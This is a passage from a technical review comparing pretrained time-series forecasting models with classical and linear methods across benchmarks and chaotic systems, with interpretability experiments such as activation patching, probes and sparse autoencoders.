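| 313 million | stable to 4,096 steps, then loses structure |
| 1 billion | keeps the pattern at all three horizons |
| 2.5 billion | keeps the pattern, more accurately |

Chronos-2 and the first Toto lost the pattern well before the 1-billion-parameter version did. Khwaja and colleagues call the test illustrative, and it does not cover unfamiliar dynamics. They also acknowledge that even the largest version loses some structure at 8,192 steps, where a properly fitted seasonal model would extrapolate cleanly. Larger models come closer to the rule, but a linear model with six weights can represent it exactly and, without noise, continue the signal indefinitely, because three sine waves have only six characteristic roots.

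### Trends

On straight lines, Chronos-2's error was 1% of the historical average's error. On exponential growth it was 24%, and the true series moved 1.9 times as far per step as the forecast. Ghoroghchian and colleagues report similar ratios for Toto and Moirai. They also counted how often a forecast fell between the historical average and the true value, which should happen about half the time. On trends and periodic signals, it happened 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai. This count ignores the size of the miss, so Chronos-2 scores 98% on straight lines even though its error there is negligible.

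*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) measures how much of a trend a model continues, using series generated from a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. The score is the slope of each 24-step forecast divided by the true slope, so 1 means the forecast continued the trend correctly and 0 means the forecast was flat.

| True trend | Chronos-Bolt, small version | Theta | ETS |
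|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.796 | 0.655 | 1.019 |
| Damped (rises, then flattens) | 0.485 | 1.161 | 1.341 |
| Exponential | 0.359 | 0.670 | 0.982 |

ETS followed linear and exponential trends almost exactly but overshot those that flattened. Chronos-Bolt always continued less than the full slope.

Cherif then looked for the same pattern in 36 real series from 19 datasets, which he split at the median trend strength, 0.816. Chronos-Bolt won on 78% of the series with weaker trends and 44% of those with stronger ones. In the weaker group, its average MASE was 0.982, compared with 1.671 for ETS, a significant difference. In the stronger group, the averages were 1.393 and 1.641, and the difference was not significant.

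The averages depend heavily on a few failures of ETS. On two datasets in the weaker group, its MASE was 5.7 and 6.9. Cherif recommends choosing the method by trend strength, but in his test on held-out datasets, an automatic rule for the choice did no better than always using Chronos-Bolt. He tested only small Chronos models. Qiao and colleagues found on TIME that most pretrained models gain more over seasonal naive when the trend is strong. The results are compatible because seasonal naive ignores trends, whereas ETS is designed to continue them.

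### A second series that contains the answer

In SimpleTimeBench's leading-indicator tests, a model also receives a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead. The copy's history therefore contains all 48 values to be forecast, and a model that recognises the shift can forecast without error. On random walks, where the target's own past gives almost no information about later changes, adding the copy only reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead supplied the future values as a known covariate with no shift, Chronos-2 reproduced them almost perfectly, so it can copy values but evidently failed to find the shift.

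Moirai and Toto scored much worse, but a fault in the test, such as scoring the forecast of the wrong series, seems a more likely cause than the models themselves. With an unrelated second random walk beside the target, Moirai's error rose from 1.07 to 4.75 times that of the last-value forecast, and Toto's rose by about as much. On one process, however, both models have exactly the same scores once a second series is present, 1.33 and 2.07 on the two measures, and two differently built models are unlikely to fail so identically. Chronos-2's result is more reliable.

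The weakness also appeared on real data. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with an 840-parameter DLinear model, fitted in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. In one test, they forecast the flow of the Delaware River at one gauge using data from another gauge upstream, where changes arrive about 14 hours earlier. In an artificial test, the second series was Nvidia's share price, shifted by 16 days so that it revealed the future.

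| Model | River, target only (MASE) | River, both series | Nvidia, target only | Nvidia, both series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 7.16 | 6.74 | 10.56 | 9.90 |
| DLinear, fitted | 8.82 | 6.69 | 11.29 | 4.29 |

Given only the target's history, Chronos-2 did better than DLinear, by 19% on the river series. With the second series as an added input, DLinear matched Chronos-2 on MASE and had a 25% lower MSE. On the share price, adding the second series cut DLinear's error by 62%. A linear model fitted to the dataset has one weight for each lag, so it can learn the delay from the training data, whereas a zero-shot model has to infer it from the input window.

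### Fine-tuning repairs one pattern at a time

Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 four times to find out whether its architecture causes these failures. Training on exponential series alone improved three measures by more than 50%, so rescaling the input window does not make exponential growth impossible to forecast. Training on all four trends together reduced the bias on exponential growth and maintained accuracy on constant, linear and staircase series.

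A third run trained the model on random series with a leading copy. The table shows some of the errors, again relative to the error from repeating the last value. A model that copied perfectly would score 0.

| Process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Logistic process | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Uniform noise | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Level with sudden jumps | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Occasional impulses | 0.44 | 0.46 |
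| Cauchy noise (extreme outliers) | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The model learned to use the second series, though far from perfectly, and it became worse on impulses and Cauchy noise. Some of the other apparent declines are artefacts of the percentage error. On normal noise, where many true values are close to zero, the percentage error rose from 1.22 to 5.58 while the absolute error fell by 28%.

The fourth run used the whole of SimpleTimeBench. The median improvement in error was only 1.4%, the model still made little use of leading copies, and it improved on some patterns but got worse on others. This shows that the training recipe does not produce all these skills together. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold them all at once, but the result does not establish that, because the model could use a leading copy in the third run and all four runs used the same learning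 rate.

### TimesFM-3 against ARIMA on nine processes

For *Foundation or Formula?*, researchers at Alexandria University generated 7,200 series from nine processes, each with 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values and 12 steps to forecast. They fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, before running any forecasts. They kept this protocol in their own archive, so no outside registry confirms the date. The classical methods received the true season length, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw values.

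| Process | Result |
|---|---|
| Two short-memory processes without season (AR and ARMA) | TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA about level |
| ARIMA with drift | classical methods slightly ahead in places |
| Seasonal ARIMA, monthly pattern that drifts | AutoARIMA 21–24% ahead from 48 values |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | AutoARIMA 4–12% ahead from 48 values |
| Level with a sudden jump | TimesFM-3 slightly ahead |
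| Logistic growth | depends on the length of history |
| Intermittent demand (mostly zeros) | depends on the error measure |
| AR process with changing volatility | about level |

The researchers expected the classical methods to win whenever the simulated process belonged to their own family, especially on short series. With 24 values, the opposite happened. On series from an exponential smoothing process, the automatic ETS method had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for seasonal naive. The 24 values cover only two yearly cycles, too few to estimate a seasonal model, so the program chose a non-seasonal one. None of the researchers' five hypotheses held without qualification.

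An ARIMA model that was given the correct structure and estimated only the coefficients beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 settings. Its forecasts are weighted sums of past values, so the comparison shows roughly how much worse TimesFM-3 is than a well-specified linear rule. The difference can be small. On the simplest process with 24 values, the error was 1.351 for ARIMA and 1.417 for TimesFM-3, which is 5% higher.

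TimesFM-3's most consistent advantage was that it never failed badly. The researchers divided each method's error by the lowest error in the same setting and recorded its worst ratio across all 36 settings.

| Method | Worst ratio to the best method |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.18 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.22 |
| TiRex | 2.24 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.75 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.06 |
| ETS | 3.50 |

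This measure was chosen after the results were known, and it depends on which methods are compared. In a version with random parameters, the classical methods had to test for a season instead of being told its length. AutoARIMA's worst ratio was then 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. AutoARIMA's ratio improved because seasonal naive no longer knew the season and so became easier to beat on the hardest setting, not because AutoARIMA became more accurate there. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, with the logistic process excluded, AutoARIMA had the better worst ratio, 1.41 against 1.80 for TimesFM-3.

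The researchers also ran the models on 1,000 monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition whose leading entries date from 2018. The competition scores forecasts by averaging two error measures, each relative to a simple seasonal baseline, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Score on 1,000 M4 series |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid of smoothing and a neural network, M4 winner | 0.848 |
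| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

Four M4 entries beat every pretrained model, and TimesFM-3 matched the entries that placed fifth to seventh. The models may have been trained on M4 data, so the researchers added 101 American economic series and scored forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not significant.

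Results on the simulated series are poor predictors of results on individual real series. For each M4 series, the researchers used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would do against AutoARIMA. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was 0.06.

### Chaotic systems

Chaotic systems follow exact equations, but tiny errors grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every Lyapunov time. DLinear ranked last on the chaotic systems of Abdelmalak and colleagues, so one would expect a nonlinear pretrained model to have its clearest advantage over a linear one on such systems.

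*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) compared five sizes of the original Chronos with five fitted models on 135 chaotic systems. Chronos received 512 values of one variable and forecast the next 300, about ten Lyapunov times. The fitted models trained on the same 512 values. The three largest versions of Chronos stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time, longer than every fitted model except N-BEATS, a neural network without attention. The two smallest versions did significantly worse. Chronos had not trained on chaotic systems, so in this test larger models did better on unfamiliar series.

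However, the fitted models had very little data. Zhang and Gilpin note that recurrent networks and reservoir computers, a type of network in which only the output layer is trained, can forecast further ahead when they have plenty of data. The comparison also did not include a linear forecaster.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, later tested a much simpler method on the same systems. It finds the stretch of history most similar to the latest values and copies what came after it. On a series with an exact cycle, this amounts to a seasonal naive forecast that does not need the cycle length specified. The method had lower errors than Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, a model pretrained on chaotic systems. Several of the pretrained models drifted towards the series average at long horizons, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute to training on squared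 error.

### Missing skill, training data or caution

Some apparent failures are correct forecasts. Jander and colleagues gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. Both models returned almost flat lines, and the paper advises against using them on such data. But the best forecast of such a series also shrinks towards the mean. With a multiple of 0.6, it falls to 0.6% of the last value after ten steps. Jander and colleagues compared a statistic of the forecast with the same statistic of the noisy series, but the best forecast does not reproduce the noise.

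Whether a forecast counts as a failure can also depend on the error measure. In the intermittent demand series of *Foundation or Formula?*, about 70% of the values are zero, so the median is zero. MASE favors forecasts near the median, and TimesFM-3 beat the general classical methods by 22 to 26% with forecasts close to zero. Forecasting zero at every step scored even better, but a shop that relied on either forecast would keep running out of stock. Using the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles instead of the median almost removed the bias toward zero.

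The flattened trends can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose the true slopes of the training series have variance $u$ around zero, and a model can measure the slope of a new window only with an error of variance $v$. The forecast with the lowest squared error then uses only part of the measured slope:

$$\text{fraction used} = \frac{u}{u+v}$$

If $v$ is a quarter of $u$, the fraction is 0.8, close to the 0.796 that Cherif measured for Chronos-Bolt on linear trends. His published ratio is an average over three noise levels. If caution explains the flattening, the ratio should approach 1 as the noise falls, which would be easy to check.

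The exponential series in SimpleTimeBench are deterministic, so noise cannot explain the errors on them. A model may have learned from its training data that fast growth rarely lasts, and the improvement after fine-tuning is evidence for this kind of bias. Jander and colleagues also suspect the training data, because almost half of Chronos-2's 23 training datasets come from energy and transport, where daily cycles are common.

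Two results look more like missing skills. Jander and colleagues generated a series that rises for a fixed number of steps and then falls for the same number. With 50 steps in each direction, the input contains two full 100-step cycles. Both models failed to reproduce this pattern, although they reproduced a sine wave with the same period and number of visible cycles. TimesFM-2.5 also failed with 25 steps in each direction, when the input contained four cycles.

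The other case is from the 48-step version of the Alexandria study. A logistic growth process had levelled off near 200 before the forecast started, so the cautious forecast, repeating the last value, was almost ideal. TimesFM-3 predicted a fall to 128 by step 48 (MASE 8.37), TimesFM-2.5 a fall to 98 (12.22) and Chronos-2 a fall to 146 (5.30). Repeating the last value had a MASE of 1.11 and AutoARIMA 2.51.

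## Experiments inside the models

A pretrained forecaster can continue a wave correctly by several methods, and the forecast alone rarely shows which one it used. Researchers have therefore designed inputs for which these methods would give different forecasts, and have changed a network's internal values while it computes a forecast.

### Three accounts of a zero-shot forecast

The simplest explanation of how the network forecasts is copying, in which it finds an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest values and repeats what came after it. The network may instead estimate a rule from the whole context, such as "each value is 0.6 times the previous one", and apply it to the latest values. A third possibility is recall, in which the network recognises the kind of series, such as hourly electricity demand, and produces a daily profile typical of such series in its pretraining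 data.

A network can combine all three, and a typical profile is a sensible starting point when the context is short. But the accounts lead to different predictions.

| Situation | Copying | Estimating a rule | Recalling a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer history | helps if it contains a closer match | helps until the estimate is precise | helps little once the domain is clear |
| Same recent values, older history from the opposite rule | forecast depends on which stretch matches best | forecast moves towards the right rule | same forecast |
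| Noisy series | repeats the noise of the copied stretch | averages the noise out | smooth, typical pattern |
| Unfamiliar domain | works | works if the type of rule is familiar | fails |

### Copying from the context

Zhang and Gilpin devised context parroting, the copying method that beat the pretrained models on chaotic systems, after noticing that Chronos often forecast such systems by repeating part of its input. The method finds the earlier stretch of the same length that is closest to the last $D$ values, excluding stretches right at the end, and copies the values that followed it. For example, if $D$ is 2 and the series ends in 3 and 7, the closest earlier pair might be 3.1 and 6.9. If 5 and 2 followed that pair, the forecast is 5, 2.

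This method's advantage over the pretrained models grew with context length. Zhang and Gilpin relate the gain from longer contexts to the system's fractal dimension $d$, which measures how much space its path fills. If $L$ past states are spread along this path, the closest one is about $L^{-1/d}$ away from the present state. When $d = 2$, quadrupling the history halves this distance. Copying therefore also becomes more accurate with longer context, so a falling error does not prove that a model has estimated a rule.

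*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism Transformers use for copying, in which pairs of attention heads in different layers complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, the pair predicts B after the next A. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such heads together could match longer stretches, which would also explain why language models can forecast time series.

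Direct evidence for that link is thin. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) disabled each of 476 components of a text-pretrained Transformer in turn and found a few that mattered most for periodic series. Disabling the top five together on 2,000 text passages raised the loss by 4.53, which divides the probability of the correct next word by about 90. Disabling any single attention head raised the loss by no more than 0.04. But the passages with the largest increases were not all repetitive, and so large an increase suggests that the five components serve a general function in the network. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

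A model can also forecast with a method that falls between copying and estimating a rule. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), a two-layer Transformer trained on one dynamical system forecast a different one without retraining. The paper concludes that the model applied a transfer operator, which describes how a distribution of states changes over time. One can estimate such an operator by dividing the range of a series into regions and counting how often the series moves from one region to another. Because this method averages over many past matches, it is less sensitive to noise than copying the single best match.

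### Two rules that share their last 96 values

Dai and colleagues, who also fitted the scaling formula for model size and history, built a test in which only older history reveals the rule. Their simplest process is

$$x_t = s\,a\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, $a$ is 0.15, 0.225 or 0.3, and the sign $s$ is +1 or −1. After a high value, the next one tends to be slightly above average under one rule and slightly below it under the other. In a second process, each value depends on the one eight steps earlier. In a third, a threshold process, it depends only on whether the last value was positive. All series have mean 0 and variance 1, so their level and spread give nothing away.

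In every test case, the last 96 values are identical under both rules, and the older values come from one rule or the other. The score is the forecast's error relative to the noise-free expected next value, divided by the error of repeating the last value. If the last value is 1 and $a$ is 0.3, the correct forecast is 0.3 or −0.3, depending on the rule. On the simplest process, the best average score possible from the 96 shared values alone is $a$, achieved by always forecasting zero.

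Both TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 improved with longer history on every process and at every rule size. The table gives scores for $a = 0.3$. The last column is the gap between the model's forecasts under the two rules at 2,048 steps, as a share of the correct gap.

| Process | Model | 96 steps | 2,048 steps | Share of the correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.324 | 0.127 | 0.81 |
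| Last value | Chronos-2 | 0.333 | 0.130 | 0.67 |
| Eight steps earlier | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.74 |
| Eight steps earlier | Chronos-2 | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.13 |
| Threshold | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.373 | 0.229 | 0.45 |
| Threshold | Chronos-2 | 0.373 | 0.252 | 0.37 |

These scores must come from some form of estimation, which could be an average over many similar moments in the past. Neither copying one stretch nor recalling a domain can explain them. On such noisy series, a copied value would include its own noise and score close to 1. Recall would give the same forecast under both rules, and a share of 0 in the last column.

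The estimates are far from the best possible. With 512 steps of history, TimesFM 2.5 scored 0.177 on the simplest process, averaged over the three sizes of $a$, while always forecasting zero scores 0.225. A procedure that knew the process and the size of $a$, and had to infer only the sign, scored below 0.001 with the same amount of history, even at the smallest $a$.

That procedure had a much easier task than TimesFM, which also had to infer the type of rule. A least-squares regression on the same 512 values is a fairer comparison. By a rough calculation, it would score about 0.05 using only the last value as input and about 0.13 using the last eight. A small linear model fitted to the window should therefore beat TimesFM on this process.

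Linear forecasters and small Transformers normally store a rule in their weights. Dai and colleagues trained DLinear and a compact PatchTST on series generated by a single rule and tested them on new 96-step inputs. With 8,192 training values, DLinear scored 0.126 on the simplest process and PatchTST scored 0.096. On the threshold process, which a linear model cannot represent exactly, DLinear scored 0.228 and PatchTST 0.187. TimesFM came close to DLinear's scores with a quarter of the history and no training on the series.

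When Dai and colleagues swapped the weights of models trained on opposite rules, the forecasts moved towards the other rule in all 54 comparisons. This is expected for DLinear, because swapping all its weights amounts to swapping the models.

### Moving the history into another forecast

TimesFM uses the same weights for every series, so information about the rule a particular series follows must be in its activations, the numbers the network computes from each input. Activation patching tests which activations carry that information. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores some of its activations, and inserts them while the network processes another input. If the second forecast changes to reflect the first input's rule, those activations carried the information.

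For donors, Dai and colleagues used four other series generated by the same rule. They ran the model on each donor twice, once with 512 steps and once with only the last 96. They then took the difference between the two runs' activations after the sixth layer, at the three tokens that cover the last 96 values. The average of these differences represents what the older history added.

They then tested transfer by adding the difference to a new series for which the model received only 96 steps. They tested recovery by giving the model all 512 steps of the new series, removing the history's contribution at those three tokens, and adding the donors' difference in its place.

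| Process | 96 steps | 96 steps plus transfer | 512 steps | 512 steps, erased | 512 steps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.177 | 0.240 | 0.212 |
| Eight steps earlier | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Threshold | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.284 | 0.262 |

On average, transfer reduced the error by 7.5%, and restoring recovered 42% of the accuracy lost by erasing. Because the donors were different series, this recovery cannot come from copied values.

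However, part of the effect does not depend on the rule. Donors whose older values were shuffled, which destroys the rule, still produced about half of the gain from transfer and a third of the gain from restoring. These donors may simply push the forecast towards the average. On the simplest process, the score after transfer (0.242) is still worse than the score from always forecasting zero (0.225).

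Donors with the opposite rule provide better evidence. They raised the transfer error by 9% and did worse than donors with the matching rule in all 324 comparisons. In Chronos-2, transfer had no effect on the error. Restoring lowered it by 6%, but donors with the opposite rule also lowered it, by 3%. The experiments cover two models, one-step forecasts and processes with a single coefficient, so they show that TimesFM 2.5 contains a transferable trace of the rule, but not that real forecasts depend on it much.

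*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) also uses patching, to trace how a signal in one series reaches the forecast of another in TimesFM-3, which has 20 layers. Inserting an event into the source series' activations had much less effect after layer 12 than after layer 11, while inserting it into the target's activations had much more. The signal apparently passes from source to target at about that depth, whether the target follows immediately or after 4 or 16 steps. TimesFM-3 therefore has a route between series, although models made little use of a leading copy of the target in SimpleTimeBench.

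### Why long contexts help

Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, give a general reason for a model to look far back even when the distant past has no effect on the future. A model that serves many series must work out which process produced the current one and then forecast from the latest values. If $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the process, the best forecast from a window $w$ is

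$$\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid w] = \int \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid w, \phi]\; p(\phi \mid w)\, d\phi$$

The forecast is an average over all plausible processes, weighted by how probable each is given the window. Suppose the last value is 10 and the process multiplies it by either 0.9 or 0.1 to get the next. At even odds, the forecast is 5. If older values raise the odds of the 0.9 process to 19 to 1, the forecast is 8.6. The recall account also has a place in the formula, because pretraining supplies the odds that apply before the model receives any data.

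If the next value depends on the last $P$ values, and these do not identify the process, a shared model provably needs a window longer than $P$ to reach the lowest possible error. In a simulation with 1,000 series and $P = 2$, networks trained on a single series were almost optimal with two values of input, while a shared network needed many more. The shared network was also nearly optimal when it received the two latest values and 46 values from an earlier part of the series.

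Butera and colleagues tested Moirai 2.0 and Timer-XL on traffic, electricity and climate data by joining the latest 24 values to an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an ordinary window. They take this as evidence that the models identify the process that generates the data. But the older stretch contains the same daily cycle as yesterday's data, so a model that copies past patterns would benefit too. The test rules out only long-range dependence on particular past values as the source of the gain.

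Pretrained models needed much longer windows than a PatchTST trained on the same kind of data to reach the same error. A linear forecaster fitted to one dataset also needs a shorter window than the pretrained models, because it has to cover far fewer processes. One way to reduce the processing that long windows require is to summarise the old history once and reuse the summary. With 720 old values and 24 recent ones, a hundred successive forecasts then require processing 3,120 values instead of 74,400.

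### Readable properties that the forecast ignores

A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that predicts a property of the series from the network's activations. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered trend, level shifts and dependence on the last value from early layers, and changes in spread and change points from deeper ones. Frequency was among the hardest properties to recover.

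If models recalled patterns by domain, a probe should be able to identify the domain from their activations. Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) tested the first Toto on Datadog's monitoring data in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* They scored probes with macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect classification. A probe on Toto's activations scored 0.484 at distinguishing application, infrastructure and database metrics, about the same as a tree model on the raw input (0.482). Toto's activations were better than the raw input for identifying the sampling interval, at 0.766 against 0.633. The three domains all come from computer monitoring, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model distinguishes electricity from finance.

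A probe may detect a property in a model's activations that does not affect its forecast. Mavani and colleagues mixed activations from series that were about to have a burst into those of calm series. The probe's prediction of bursts rose as intended, but the forecasts did not become consistently burstier.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, measured this gap in nine pretrained models. They generated pairs of series with identical noise that differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend. They then compared how much the model's forecast changed with how much the forecast of an observer who knew the law behind the series would change. A response of 1 matches the observer, 0 means no response, and a negative number means a change in the wrong direction. The last column gives the median response over seven laws.

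| Model | Slope readable by a probe (1 = as well as the observer) | Response to slope | Response to frequency | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Toto, first version | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
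| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

A probe could read the slope almost perfectly in Time-MoE and Timer-XL, yet a steeper trend in the history moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. In TimesFM-3, the probe read the slope poorly, but the forecast responded correctly. How well a probe can read the slope is thus a poor guide to how the forecast uses it. Across all nine models and seven laws, the median response was 0.46. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable caution, because the observer was given the law and the noise level and the models were not.

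Other researchers change the activations to steer the forecast. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) identifies the direction in the activations of MOMENT and Chronos that separates, for example, periodic from constant series. Adding that direction to the activations for a constant series biases the output towards a periodic one. *time2time* (2025) describes a coarser method that replaces the mean and spread of one series' activations with those of another to simulate rare events.

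Successful steering shows that a direction can change the forecast, but not that the model uses it on ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues found an edit that produced the desired change in all 63 combinations of model and law. However, feeding the altered series to the models changed the activations in almost entirely different directions, and 99.6% of the energy of those changes had no direct effect on the forecast.

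Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without a list of concepts. They rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained them on six points in the 710-million-parameter Chronos. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Mishra labelled 17% of the features by correlating them with artificial series. In the middle of the encoder, the part of Chronos that processes the history, 1,024 features responded to upward level shifts and only 45 to seasonal patterns. In the encoder's last layer, 1,439 responded to seasonal patterns.

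Mishra removed 392 features one at a time, and the CRPS on ETT data rose every time, by up to 38.6 for a feature in the middle layer. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on periodic patterns.

The data support this only weakly. In the last layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost the same amount, about 2.4, but removing all 200 together left it unchanged. Most likely, the rise came from replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation, regardless of which feature was removed. The large effects in the middle layer are harder to attribute to this replacement. But the conclusion about that layer still depends on which labels are common there, and three quarters of its features have no label.

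### The category-error argument

*Position* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection to pretrained forecasters that would apply whatever the experiments found inside them. It argues that a universal forecaster rests on a category error, because time series are a data format and not a shared domain of meaning. Edges obey the same optics in every photograph, but a spike in a share price and a spike in a heart recording share only their shape.

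In the formal version of the argument, a model can learn efficiently only if its data share symmetries, which are changes that preserve the data's meaning. Multiplying a series of financial returns by a constant is harmless, but doing the same to a heart recording can make a healthy signal look diseased. No symmetry holds across all domains, so the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the length of the series. The position paper proposes, as an open hypothesis, that a universal model therefore degenerates into a computationally intensive smoothing filter.

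The position paper argues that short histories are ambiguous, so a large model may not be able to identify the domain and then apply the matching rule, as a mixture of experts might. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be a share price with a steady drift or a control system approaching a target of 10.

The example is wrong because a first-order system of that kind would slow down from the start and produce 1, 2, 2.89, 3.68, 4.38. The general point is still correct, and the paired series with identical last 96 values are a real case of it. But those pairs also show the remedy, since the older history identified the rule and the models made partial use of that history.

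The formal argument is also weaker than it looks, because it treats any sequence as possible, while a forecaster only needs some continuations to be more probable than others. Daily and weekly cycles appear in most domains, so a worst-case bound has little relevance to their data.

Proponents can also cite the leaderboards. The position paper attributes much of the models' success there to memorisation, leaked test data and error measures that reward smooth forecasts, but the results on TIME make leakage unlikely to explain most of it. Xilin Dai and Qiang Xu, who co-wrote the position paper, later co-wrote the study with the scaling formula, which gives developers empirical support for pretraining larger models.

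The disagreement is narrower than the position paper's title suggests. The paper accepts pretrained models for new series without history, and favours large models for related domains such as electricity load and traffic. Its strongest practical claim is that no model can predict an outside event, such as a policy change, from past values alone. This limit applies equally to ARIMA and linear forecasters.

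The paper proposes to measure how quickly a model recovers after such an event at time $t_I$:

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

$E$ is the error at one time step, and $E_{\text{baseline}}$ is the average error before the event. A linear forecaster with fixed weights might never recover, while a pretrained model could adapt as its context fills with new data. Under this definition, a single step with low error by chance counts as recovery. A usable definition would need to average the error over several steps and many events.

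### A testable meaning of temporal reasoning

The claim that a forecaster reasons about time is informative only if some forecasters would fail a test of it. One workable definition is that the model infers from the context which of several kinds of rule produced the series, then applies that rule to a current state whose continuation can't be copied from the context.

Each part of the definition suggests an experiment. Pairs of series with identical recent values test whether the model infers the rule, provided that noise makes copying useless and both series look equally typical of their domain. Pairs that differ in one parameter test whether it applies the rule correctly. The forecast must change by the right amount, so a response of 0.46 is a partial failure even though its direction is correct. To exclude recall, experimenters need combinations of rules that they can show are missing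 from the pretraining data, such as a cycle that lengthens by a fixed number of steps each time.

The comparison also needs a regression fitted to the same window. On a linear process, least squares recovers the rule and adjusts when it changes, and few people would call that reasoning. To show reasoning, the model therefore has to beat the regression on processes that a weighted sum cannot represent. On the threshold process, TimesFM 2.5 with 2,048 steps of input only matched a DLinear trained on 8,192 values. Nobody has yet given both the same 2,048 values.
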